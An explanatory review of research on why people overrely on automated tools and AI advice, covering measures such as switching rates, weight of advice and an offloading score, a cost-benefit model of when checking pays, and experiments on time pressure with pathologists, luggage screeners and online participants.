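# Time pressure, workload and incentives as causes of reliance on automated tools

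## What reliance on a tool is and how it is measured

People who work with automated tools often accept a tool's output without checking whether it is right. Researchers have studied this habit for decades in cockpits and hospitals, and more recently among users of generative AI. A common explanation is that people trust the tool too much and so don't check its output enough. Another is that checking takes time, and deadlines, caseloads or employers' targets leave people too little of it. The two explanations call for different remedies, and we need a few definitions to tell them apart.

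Reliance on a tool means acting on its output or letting it do part of the work, whether or not that is the right choice. For example, a reviewer at a health insurer decides whether to pay or deny each claim after seeing a recommendation from the insurer's software. She relies on the software when she follows its recommendation, or when she lets it summarise a medical file she would otherwise have read. She overrelies when she accepts wrong output that she could have caught, such as a recommendation to deny a claim for knee surgery when the file shows that the policy covers it. If nothing in the file had revealed the error, accepting the recommendation would have been bad luck rather than overreliance. She underrelies when she denies a claim that the software rightly recommends paying. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, whether right or wrong. Checking is the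 time she spends finding out whether a recommendation is right before she acts on it.

Dependence is a lasting state, unlike overreliance, which is a single decision. After three years the reviewer may no longer read policy documents, or may no longer know how to. The insurer can become dependent too. If it has halved its staff because the software made reviewers faster, it cannot go back to reading every file, even if the remaining reviewers still know how.

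Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse", and the older literature pairs that term with "disuse", the rejection of a tool's capabilities. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, kept both terms but cautioned that treating reliance as a yes-or-no matter is a simplification, because people rely on automation to varying degrees. Experimenters still mostly treat reliance as yes-or-no.

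### Trust, automation bias and complacency

In *Trust in automation and automation designers*, Culley and Madhavan (2013) quote Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count only the action as overreliance, and they note that people also rely on tools to save time, reduce workload or avoid risk. A claims reviewer may follow software she thinks is mediocre because she has six minutes per claim, while a colleague who thinks it is excellent may still open every file because an auditor samples his work. Predictions of their reliance based on a trust questionnaire would be wrong for both.

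Ibrahim and colleagues trace overreliance to misaligned trust or expectations. That seems too narrow, because a reviewer with six minutes may know the software's exact error rate and still let a wrong denial through. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, notes that people under high workload often consciously decide to rely even on imperfect automation.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who describe automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a claims reviewer reads the software's advice, "deny: pre-existing condition", and never opens the medical history. Complacency means monitoring an automated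 system too little, so that its failures go unnoticed. Suppose the software pays small claims by itself and the reviewer only watches for odd ones. After months of seeing nothing odd, she may look less often and miss a fraudulent claim.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, give three conditions for complacency: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some standard requires, and performance fails as a result. The standard in the second condition is hard to set, because how often a person should check the system depends on how much time and effort each check takes.

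In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate automation bias from complacency by the kind of error the automation makes. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. This distinction is useful for designing experiments, but the two overlap under Mosier's definition of automation bias, which also includes problems that people overlook because the system failed to flag them.

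### Time pressure, workload and incentives

Time pressure means having less time for a task than the person needs to do it as they normally would. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) created time pressure without adding to the workload. They hired 40 freelance developers to build one small web application each with AI tools, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four.

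Workload is the amount of work a person must handle at once or in a given period. An operator who steers by hand while monitoring an automated gauge has a high workload, even if there is no deadline. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), describes complacency as occurring when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

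Incentives are what a person stands to gain or lose by accepting, checking or overriding a tool's output. A reviewer with one claim to assess and a free afternoon has neither time pressure nor a heavy workload, but she still has a reason to go along with the software if every override lowers her annual rating.

Time pressure, workload and incentives tend to occur together in a real office. Fifty claims due by five o'clock create both a heavy workload and time pressure, and a target for claims closed is an incentive that creates both. An experiment that isolates one driver makes its effect easier to identify but is less like real work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, acknowledge this limitation in their own experiment, which put pathologists under a ten-second countdown. In clinics, time usually runs short because there are too many cases.

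### Counting accepted advice

The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings in which clinicians accepted incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. Researchers need to know which advice was wrong to calculate this share, so they plant errors or choose cases with settled answers.

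The figure leaves out the cases where the tool is right. Suppose the software is right on 90 of 100 claims. Ana accepts every recommendation, while Ben is suspicious and overrides 25.

| | Advice accepted | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (90 claims) | Correct reliance: Ana 90, Ben 70 | Underreliance: Ana 0, Ben 20 |
| Tool wrong (10 claims) | Overreliance, if the error was catchable: Ana 10, Ben 5 | Correct override: Ana 0, Ben 5 |

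Ben overrelies half as often as Ana but makes 25 wrong decisions to her 10, because rejecting a right recommendation is also a wrong decision when the only choices are to pay or deny. If the software were right only half the time, the same habits would give Ana 50 wrong decisions and Ben about 36. Whether more reliance is worse depends on how good the tool is, which recommendations the person rejects, and how serious each kind of mistake is, which the table does not show. So a finding that people accept more advice under a deadline does not show that the deadline did harm, because some of the extra advice they accepted may have been right.

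### Counting switches

Accepting a tool's advice also doesn't show that the advice influenced the decision. Ben might have denied the knee surgery without the software. Experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used a procedure like this. The usual measure is how often people switch to the tool's answer when their first answer differs from it.

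Switching to a tool's advice can improve an answer, so *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measures separately how often people accept correct advice that contradicts their own answer and how often they keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues shows why the split matters. Twenty-eight pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate displayed. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing. In 560 assisted estimates, the participants crossed to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, 29 times to a right answer and 38 times to a wrong one. By that count the advice did slightly more harm than good, yet the same participants' average estimate was closer to the truth with the AI than without it.

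The measured rate also depends on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 of all 560 assisted estimates. That total includes every case in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must be higher among the cases where the pathologist began right and the AI was wrong. But some of the 67 switches might have happened without any AI, because people who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, do not always give the same number. No group repeated the task unaided, so the number of such switches is unknown.

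Measuring reliance by switching leaves out cases where the person and the tool agree from the start. If the reviewer leans towards a wrong denial and the software recommends the same, she has nothing to switch, though the recommendation may be why she stopped reading. Raees and Papangelis found that studies treat such cases differently. Ten of the studies they reviewed counted any wrong final answer that matched wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten looked only at initial disagreements and defined overreliance as giving up a right first answer. Percentages from the two groups are therefore not comparable.

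The procedure has another drawback for studying time pressure. It requires participants to answer before they see the recommendation, which makes them do the work that a hurried person would skip. The claims reviewer sees the recommendation together with the claim and does not have to decide first. Experiments of this design therefore probably understate how much people rely on tools in jobs like hers.

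### Weight of advice

Many decisions are amounts, and for these researchers use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the reviewer first estimates the payable amount at $4,000, the software shows $6,000, and she settles on $4,800. She has moved $800 of a possible $2,000, so her weight on the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she settled halfway between the two figures, and 1 means she adopted the software's figure. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the distance between her final answer and the tool's is not an adequate measure of reliance, because she can end up near the tool's answer either by moving toward it or by starting there.

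People typically move their estimates about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters who saw a recommendation from an enterprise AI system moved 38% of the way on average. Rosbach and colleagues add that moving halfway would generally be sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate. Presumably the adviser should also be about as accurate as the person.

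The formula does not include the correct amount. A weight of 0.4 cost the insurer $800 if $4,000 was correct, but the reviewer moved too little if the correct amount was $6,000.

The formula also works poorly when the reviewer's first estimate is close to the advice. If the two are equal, it divides by zero. If she starts at $5,900, is advised $6,000 and ends at $6,200, the weight is 3. Researchers often change values above 1 to 1 and negative values to 0, which can distort the average. Rosbach and colleagues instead divide the distance she moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether she moved toward the advice or away from it. A reviewer who drops from $4,000 to $3,200 after being advised $6,000 has a weight of −0.4 on the standard formula but 0.22 on the alternative, which makes it look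 as if she followed the advice slightly.

An average can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.4 could come from a group in which everyone moves 40% of the way towards the advice, or from one in which four people in ten adopt it and six ignore it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore examines whether people changed their answer at all separately from how far they moved. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose a reviewer fully adopts advice that is $100 from her estimate and ignores advice that is $10,000 away. The mean of her two weights is 0.5. A least-squares line through the origin, fitted to the same two cases, has a slope of about 0.0001 because this method gives more influence to large gaps.

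All these measures assume that the advice is a single answer. If the software drafts a denial letter and the reviewer keeps two paragraphs but rewrites the third, she has neither accepted nor rejected the draft. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the text she keeps and whether she opens the sources. Padmakumar and colleagues' offloading score estimates the share of work steps that the tool saved.

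### Why one session says little about dependence

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance from overdependence, which is a lasting pattern, and say that either can occur without the other. For example, a person can overrely on a tool once without being dependent on it, or depend on it for years without accepting any of its errors. Ibrahim and colleagues regard the loss of mental arithmetic to calculators as fairly harmless, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow.

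Few experiments last long enough to show any of this. Raees and Papangelis found that the usual metrics cover one-off interactions, and that studies seldom explore how reliance changes over time or measure loss of skill. The reasons seem mostly practical. The standard measures score one decision at a time against a known answer, so an hour of decisions yields a publishable result. Twenty of the 22 studies used crowd workers or other lay participants, who have no job in which they could come to depend on the tool. Testing for dependence requires one group to use a tool for months while a comparable group goes without it. Both groups must then do the work unaided, which employers have little reason to allow.

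The pathologists worked alone in the first session and with the AI in the second, so the experiment can show how much they relied on it that day. It did not test them again without the AI to see whether they could still do the work as well as before.

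## When checking a tool's output is worth the time

A worker who sees a tool's recommendation can accept it at once or check it first. Checking always takes time, and if the tool is usually right, most checks find no error. A simple model shows when a worker who considers only her own interests would check.

### The checking rule

Suppose the claims reviewer's software is right with probability p. A check takes t minutes, and if the recommendation is wrong, the check reveals the error with probability d. A minute is worth v to her, which depends on what else she could do with it. An error that gets through does her harm B, such as rework or a reprimand. Overriding the software puts a burden c on her, such as having to write a justification.

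If she accepts without checking, her expected cost is (1 − p)B. If she checks, she spends vt for certain, and when the recommendation is wrong she either catches the error and pays c or misses it and pays B. Her expected cost is then vt + (1 − p)[dc + (1 − d)B]. Checking is the cheaper option when

(1 − p) × d × (B − c) > v × t

The left side is what an average check saves her, and the right side is what it costs.

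In this made-up example, the software is right 95% of the time, and an error that gets through costs her $100. A check takes six minutes and catches 60% of errors, and overriding the software is free. Five of every 100 recommendations are wrong, so checking all 100 catches three errors and saves her $300, or $3.00 per check. The table shows how the decision changes with the value of her time and the cost of overriding.

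| Situation | Value of a minute (v) | Cost of overriding (c) | Benefit of a check | Cost of a check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | $0.30 | $0 | $3.00 | $1.80 | Yes |
| Deadline | $0.80 | $0 | $3.00 | $4.80 | No |
| Costly override, no deadline | $0.30 | $50 | $1.50 | $1.80 | No |
| Override costs more than the error, time is free | $0 | $120 | −$0.60 | $0 | No |

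When overrides are free, she stops checking once a minute of her time is worth more than $0.50. In the last row, she would not check however much free time she had, because finding an error leaves her worse off than missing it.

The rule also means that more accurate software may not reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose the vendor raises the software's accuracy from 95% to 98%. On an ordinary day, a check now saves her only $1.20 and still costs $1.80, so she stops checking. Two errors in every 100 recommendations get through, the same number as when the software was worse and she checked everything. She saves a lot of time, but the policyholders gain nothing, and the share of wrong advice she accepts rises from 40% to 100%.

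The rule assumes that she never overrides correct advice by mistake, which matters because most of the advice is correct. If checking led her to override 2% of the correct recommendations, and each of those mistakes also cost her $100, she would lose an average of $1.90 per check. The benefit would fall from $3.00 to $1.10, and checking would no longer be worth her time even on an ordinary day. The rule also treats all claims alike, although she could check only those that look odd, and it allows only a full check or none.

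B includes only her own cost, and other people may lose much more. If a wrong denial costs a policyholder $2,000, a check is worth $60 to policyholders on average, far more than the $4.80 it costs her under the deadline. So it may be sensible for her to skip a check that others would want her to make.

### What each pressure changes

Time pressure raises v, because time she spends on one claim leaves less for the others before the deadline. A very tight deadline can also rule out the full check. If she has only two minutes, she has to make a shorter check, which presumably catches fewer errors.

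A heavy workload raises v too, because she has more claims to get through and checking one leaves less time for the rest. It may also lower d if she has to monitor something else while she reads.

Incentives mostly determine B and c. An auditor who samples her files raises B, and a manager who questions every override raises c. A bonus for each claim closed raises v, even on days with no deadline.

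Trust enters the rule as her belief about p. If she thinks the software is right 99% of the time, a check seems to save her only $0.60, and she skips it even on an ordinary day. Telling her that the true figure is 95% raises the apparent saving to $3.00. That is enough to make her check on an ordinary day, but not under the deadline, when a check costs $4.80. Correcting her trust may therefore work in a quiet office but not in a busy one, which is a reason for caution when judging this remedy from a test without deadlines.

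### Evidence that people respond to the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar cost-benefit account in five studies with 731 crowd workers in the United States. Each maze that participants saw had four possible exits, and an AI suggested which one was right. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in about one maze in five. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

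Without an explanation, participants had to solve the maze to check the suggested exit. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so they only had to follow the path and check whether it crossed one.

In the first study, people overrelied on suggestions that came without an explanation more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in the small mazes, which people could solve quickly anyway, or in the medium ones, where the researchers had expected a benefit. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right"), which participants had to trace through the maze themselves. They overrelied more with the written directions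 than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.

This fits the rule if a larger maze raises t and a highlighted path lowers it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think it also explains why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In one of those experiments, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation was a list of calories by ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as guessing the total, so the explanation did little to make checking easier.

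The fourth study changed the reward and used only large mazes. Each of 114 participants solved half of their mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and the other half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents, as the rule predicts when B rises.

The bonuses were small relative to the effort, though. Participants earned a base rate of $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. Catching every error of an AI that is wrong one time in five would earn an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher bonus, equal to 30 seconds of base pay, and less than one second's pay at the lower bonus. That may be why the highlighted path seems to have mattered more. Its estimated effect was more than twice that of the fifty-fold increase in the bonus, although the two estimates come from separate statistical models.

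If people cared only about earnings, hardly anyone would have checked for a one-cent bonus, or in the first three studies, which paid nothing extra for accuracy. Yet the highlighted path reduced overreliance there too, so at least some people were using it to check. Presumably they disliked being wrong, and a few said they enjoyed the mazes. B has to include such motives, so it is hard to measure in a real job.

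The fifth study measured how much people valued easier checking. Its 76 participants chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion and a smaller sum for solving it with an explanation too. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum after each choice to find the amount at which a participant valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The stakes were tiny, with 100 credits worth ten cents at most, but people did pay to make the task easier.

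None of the five studies varied how much time people had. They support the parts of the rule about how much effort a check takes and how much an error matters, but they don't show what happens when a deadline makes each minute more valuable. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who had no time to read an explanation for each patient and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In the terms of the rule, they wanted to get a reliable figure for p once so that they would not have to spend t on every patient.

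A maze also has only one right exit. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, point out that most research on overreliance has used multiple-choice decisions of this kind. The rule is harder to apply to a denial letter drafted by AI, which may contain a wrong policy number, a misleading sentence and some clumsy phrasing. These errors differ in importance and in how long they take to find, so the reviewer might reasonably check only the policy number.

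### When a tool makes people think harder

The checking rule starts once the tool has given its answer. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, ask how a tool changes the amount of thinking a person does compared with having no tool. They use a kind of economic model known as rational inattention, in which a person decides how much to learn before acting. Learning more makes a good decision more likely but takes more mental effort. In the standard version the person maximises

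expected payoff − λ × information gained

Information gained is the expected reduction in uncertainty, which economists measure as entropy. λ is how burdensome each unit is to acquire, so it is higher for a person who is short of time or busy with several tasks. She can look more or less closely instead of choosing only between a six-minute check and none, so a deadline may make her check less thoroughly before it makes her stop checking.

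The machine in this model provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which the person can take in without effort. *Human and Machine* shows that this information always improves the overall accuracy of decisions, though it can make some types of error, such as false positives, more common. It can also make people put in more effort, surprisingly when they are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking.

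A simplified example with the earlier numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the reviewer has no software. Reading a file takes six minutes and catches 60% of frauds, and each fraud she misses costs her $100. Reading a file saves her $1.20 on average but costs her $4.80 under the deadline, so she pays every claim unread.

Now the insurer installs software that compares billing codes and flags 100 of the 1,000 claims, including all 20 fraudulent ones. One flagged claim in five is fraudulent, so reading a flagged file is worth $12. She reads all 100, although she is as busy as before. Any honest claims she misjudges and denies are the extra false positives, since she denied none when she paid everything.

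In a quiet week, when a minute of her time is worth only $0.10, reading a file costs $0.60. Without the software she would read all 1,000 files, but with it she can skip the 900 it did not flag. The software makes her read more files when she is busy and fewer when she is not.

Even if hurried workers rarely check a tool's output, the tool may not have made them careless, because they might have looked at even less without it. Testing whether it did requires a comparison group that works under the same deadline without the tool.

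The result about accuracy is mathematical and assumes that the machine's information is correct. Correct information that takes no effort to get cannot hurt someone who uses it sensibly. Studies of overreliance, however, usually involve reviewers who overestimate the accuracy of software that is sometimes wrong, and such software can hurt them.

### Habit and missed errors

Many psychologists would object that people do not choose whether to check. On one common view, people make most decisions quickly and automatically, and only sometimes think slowly and deliberately. A recommendation may anchor a person's judgement before she has considered the case. A reviewer who has clicked "accept" 4,000 times probably clicks it again without deliberating.

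Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that the weighing can be subconscious. That reply is a little too easy, because some set of hidden costs could then explain almost any behaviour. A better test is whether people change what they do when the costs change. They did in the bonus study, where the same people, given mazes of the same size, accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was one cent. If they had been acting out of habit, regardless of costs, the rate would have been the same in both halves of the study.

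Habits may still be slow to change when working conditions do. Suppose the reviewer learned to accept recommendations on sight during a year of tight deadlines, and then the deadlines go away. The rule predicts that she will start checking again as soon as she has enough time to make it worthwhile. If she is acting out of habit, she may take months to change, or may never change. Sessions of about 20 minutes with crowd workers are too short to show whether such habits persist.

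People can also check a tool's output and miss the error. The rule accounts for this with d, the chance that a check finds the error, but measures of overreliance usually do not distinguish failed checks from skipped ones. A participant who spends three minutes on a large maze and gets lost is counted in the same way as one who accepts the wrong exit immediately. Some of the extra overreliance in larger mazes may therefore come from failed checks. The researchers had chosen medium and large mazes that at least one of six people in a pretest got wrong.

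In the third maze study, 15 people saw a highlighted path that turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. That seems right, although each person saw only about three wrong suggestions. The blue line made errors both quicker to find and harder to miss, so we cannot tell from this result whether people accept wrong suggestions without it because checking takes too long or because they overlook the errors.

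Researchers can distinguish skipped checks from failed ones by recording what people look at. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, logged how long participants spent on each level of information, how often they clicked and how many pages they visited.

This difference matters when trying to reduce overreliance by giving people more time. With more time, a worker gives up less other work to make a check, which helps if she would otherwise skip it. It helps much less if she already checks but misses the error, unless looking longer helps her see it. The two problems can also make each other worse. If the reviewer's checks caught only 30% of errors instead of 60%, each check would save her $1.50 and cost $1.80 on an ordinary day. Once she noticed how rarely she found an error, she would have good reason to stop checking.

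## What deadlines do to reliance

The checking rule predicts that people accept more advice unchecked under a deadline. The maze experiments did not test this, but other researchers have imposed time limits, with mixed results. Hurried people relied on the tool more in some experiments and no more than usual in others, and in one they followed it less.

### Pathologists under a countdown

In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues set no time limit for ten of the 20 images and a ten-second countdown for the other ten. They did this both when participants worked alone and when participants saw the AI's estimate. The AI was a working image-recognition model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

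Harmful switches, in which participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, were equally common with and without the countdown (19 of 280 estimates in each case, about 7%). But participants' estimates did move closer to the AI's with the countdown. The average weight of advice, in the version that always lies between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017, meaning that a gap this large would arise less than 2% of the time if the countdown had no effect). This increase was about as large as the 0.06 decrease associated with each step up in professional experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15 years.

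The extra weight may have been reasonable. When the pathologists worked alone, their average error was 13.6 percentage points without a time limit and 15.3 with the countdown. With the AI, it was 11.7 and 12.2. Their own estimates became less accurate under time pressure and the AI's did not, so it made sense to rely on the AI a little more. Doing so may even have offset some of the accuracy lost to the countdown, although the test for that was far from statistically significant.

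Some of the rise may also be noise. Each participant apparently had the same time limit for a given image in both rounds, and two hurried estimates of one image probably differ more than two careful ones. Because the measure ignores direction, it can rise when people are merely less consistent. Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression that predicts the assisted estimate from the person's earlier estimate and the AI's. Under the countdown, the coefficient for the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the one for the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This is better evidence because the regression accounts for the direction of movement. But a noisier first estimate predicts the second less well, which would shift weight in the regression towards the AI's estimate even if nobody relied on it more.

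Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. In the harmful switches, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. However, there were only 19 such switches in each condition, and the errors had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

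Participants did not seem to notice any difference. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which analyses what appear to be the same 560 estimates, reports average confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. If hurried pathologists feel as sure as unhurried ones, a laboratory can't rely on them to flag the estimates that need a second look.

### Searching luggage in five seconds

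*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports an experiment in which 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. One group had five seconds per image and the other had ten. For half of the images, an automated aid indicated beforehand whether the bag contained a weapon, and it was right 85% of the time. Participants uncovered each image bit by bit with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it each person looked at before deciding.

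Rieger and colleagues found no sign that participants relied more on the aid when hurried. Participants judged 90.4% of images correctly when they had ten seconds and 83.7% when they had five, and the aid did not clearly reduce this drop in accuracy. With the aid, they stopped searching harmless bags earlier, as one would expect if they relied on it for part of the search, but the shorter limit did not strengthen this tendency.

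If missing a weapon is much worse than opening a harmless bag, the hurried group's problem looks more like underreliance than overreliance. The aid missed only one weapon in 30, while the hurried group missed roughly 15% of them, averaged over images with and without the aid. Some of those misses may be due to people running out of time, because no answer counted as "no weapon". The aid also raised a false alarm on eight of every 30 harmless bags, so an airport that always followed the aid would have to search more than a quarter of harmless bags by hand.

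The researchers excluded three people from the analysis, all from the five-second group, because in the second half of the experiment they either never responded or uncovered nothing before deciding. Someone who uncovers nothing and answers while an aid's answer is on display is relying on the aid about as much as a person can. If any of the three had the aid in that half, excluding them would have made the five-second group look less reliant than it was.

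Rieger and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments in which extreme time pressure made people follow automated aids more. They suggest that those experiments set much tighter limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their task was also fairly easy. Participants were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it, so they had little to gain by following it more.

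### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

The timing of the advice also matters. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two luggage-screening experiments in which participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some participants had no aid, and others had either a highly reliable or a less reliable one.

In one experiment, participants with an aid saw its advice before they inspected the image, and the shorter time limit hurt performance with or without the aid. In the other, the advice came after they had inspected the image, and the shorter limit hurt only those who worked without an aid. One possible reason is that people who have already looked can use the advice to catch what they missed, whereas people who see it first may let it guide or shorten their search. Participants with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would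 have done alone, even when the advice came late, so seeing it later did not teach them when to follow it.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured how much time late advice adds. Participants recruited online solved logic puzzles in which they used a sick alien's symptoms and a list of rules to choose a medicine for it. Each alien had a best medicine, worth one point, and a workable but inferior one, worth half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. As its reason, it gave an intermediate symptom that participants could verify.

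In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some had no AI, some saw its recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change, and others got a random mix. Half of the participants also saw two clocks, one counting down the 20 minutes and the other a "recommended" 60 seconds per puzzle. The last column of the table shows how often people's final answer matched the AI's when it had recommended an inferior or wrong medicine.

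| Assistance | Clocks | Average score per puzzle | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Hidden | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No AI | Shown | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | Hidden | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Shown | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | Hidden | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Shown | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When the advice came first, the clocks raised acceptance of flawed advice from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that time pressure increases overreliance. The average score hardly fell, though, perhaps partly because half of the flawed recommendations were workable medicines. A hurried participant who accepts one loses half a point but saves the time needed to find the best medicine.

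At these speeds, a participant with the clocks showing would get through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes if the advice came before her own answer and about 22 if it came after. With early advice she would earn roughly 22 points and lose about eight to mistakes, while with late advice she would earn roughly 17 and lose about five. The better order depends on whether treating a patient wrongly is worse than leaving one untreated.

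The clocks did not reduce the time available. Both groups had 20 minutes, and there was no penalty for spending more than the recommended 60 seconds on a puzzle. Even so, participants who saw the advice first took only 41 seconds on average. Either they felt hurried or they took the clock as a hint about how fast to work. An insurer that puts a timer on its reviewers' screens might therefore get the effects of a deadline without setting one.

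People can keep hurrying after the clocks are gone. In the other experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with clocks in every second shift. When the advice came first, they accepted 51% of flawed recommendations without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance. But people who began without clocks kept up the faster pace in their second untimed shift, after one shift under the clocks, so the comparison between timed and untimed shifts probably understates the clocks' effect. The checking rule leaves out habits like this one, which formed within minutes.

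The best order may also differ between people. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants who got a random mix into those who accepted flawed advice often and those who did so less often. With the clocks showing, frequent accepters scored about 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and about 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when the advice came first. The researchers chose this comparison after the fact, so it needs replication before firms design software around it.

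### When less time means less reliance

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, divided the time limit into the time people had to look at the problem before giving a first answer and the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task. People followed the AI more when they had more time to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues, describing the same study, say that cutting the decision time usually reduced reliance.

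This looks like the opposite of what the checking rule predicts, but the rule applies only when accepting the advice is the quickest option. A deadline makes people more likely to keep whichever answer is already in place. When a claims reviewer opens a file and finds the software's "deny" already filled in, accepting it is quickest. Once she has entered her own decision, leaving it alone is quickest, because switching to the software's recommendation means reading it, comparing it with her own reasoning and deciding that she was wrong.

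The pathologists' results fit this account too. Their first estimates were two weeks old when they saw the AI's, so the AI's figure was their closest thing to a ready answer, and they relied on it more when hurried. The results from the alien puzzles fit less well. Participants who answered before seeing the advice accepted 44% of flawed recommendations with the clocks showing and 36% without them, while this account implies they should have accepted fewer under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues call the increase marginal and point out that they did not vary the time for the two phases separately. Hurrying the first answer probably makes it worse, which gives people more reason to change it, but hurrying the second look makes a change harder, and their experiment did both at once.

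A manager might try to reduce overreliance by asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice. If reviewers then have only a few seconds to compare the advice with their own answers, they may keep wrong answers and ignore good advice. The procedure would still look like a success if the manager measured only how often reviewers accepted wrong advice.

### Open-ended work with generative AI

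A developer who builds an application with an AI tool has no single recommendation to accept or reject, so Padmakumar and colleagues estimate instead how much longer the work would have been without the tool:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Here n is the number of steps the person took, and m is the estimated number she would have needed without the tool. The researchers record her keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and a program groups these into steps such as "write the login form". A language model then identifies the steps where she used AI and, for each one, lists the steps an average person would have taken to reach the same result alone. Adding those to the steps she did unaided gives m.

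Suppose a developer finishes a task in 100 steps and uses AI in ten of them. If those ten would have taken 60 steps by hand, m is 90 + 60 = 150, and her score is 50/150, or 0.33. A score of 0 means the tool saved no steps.

The score depends on how well the language model generates steps for work that never took place. Human raters gave more than 85% of a sample of these steps at least three out of five for plausibility, but that is a fairly lenient test. The average person may also represent a particular developer poorly. An expert who could have written the login form in two steps gets the same credit for offloading as a beginner who would have needed 20.

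Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on the 40 freelance developers, who were given either one hour or four. It averaged 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The groups did not differ clearly on more familiar measures. AI had written 15.2% of the code in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the four-hour group, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.072). Self-reported mental load was almost identical, at 3.63 and 3.56.

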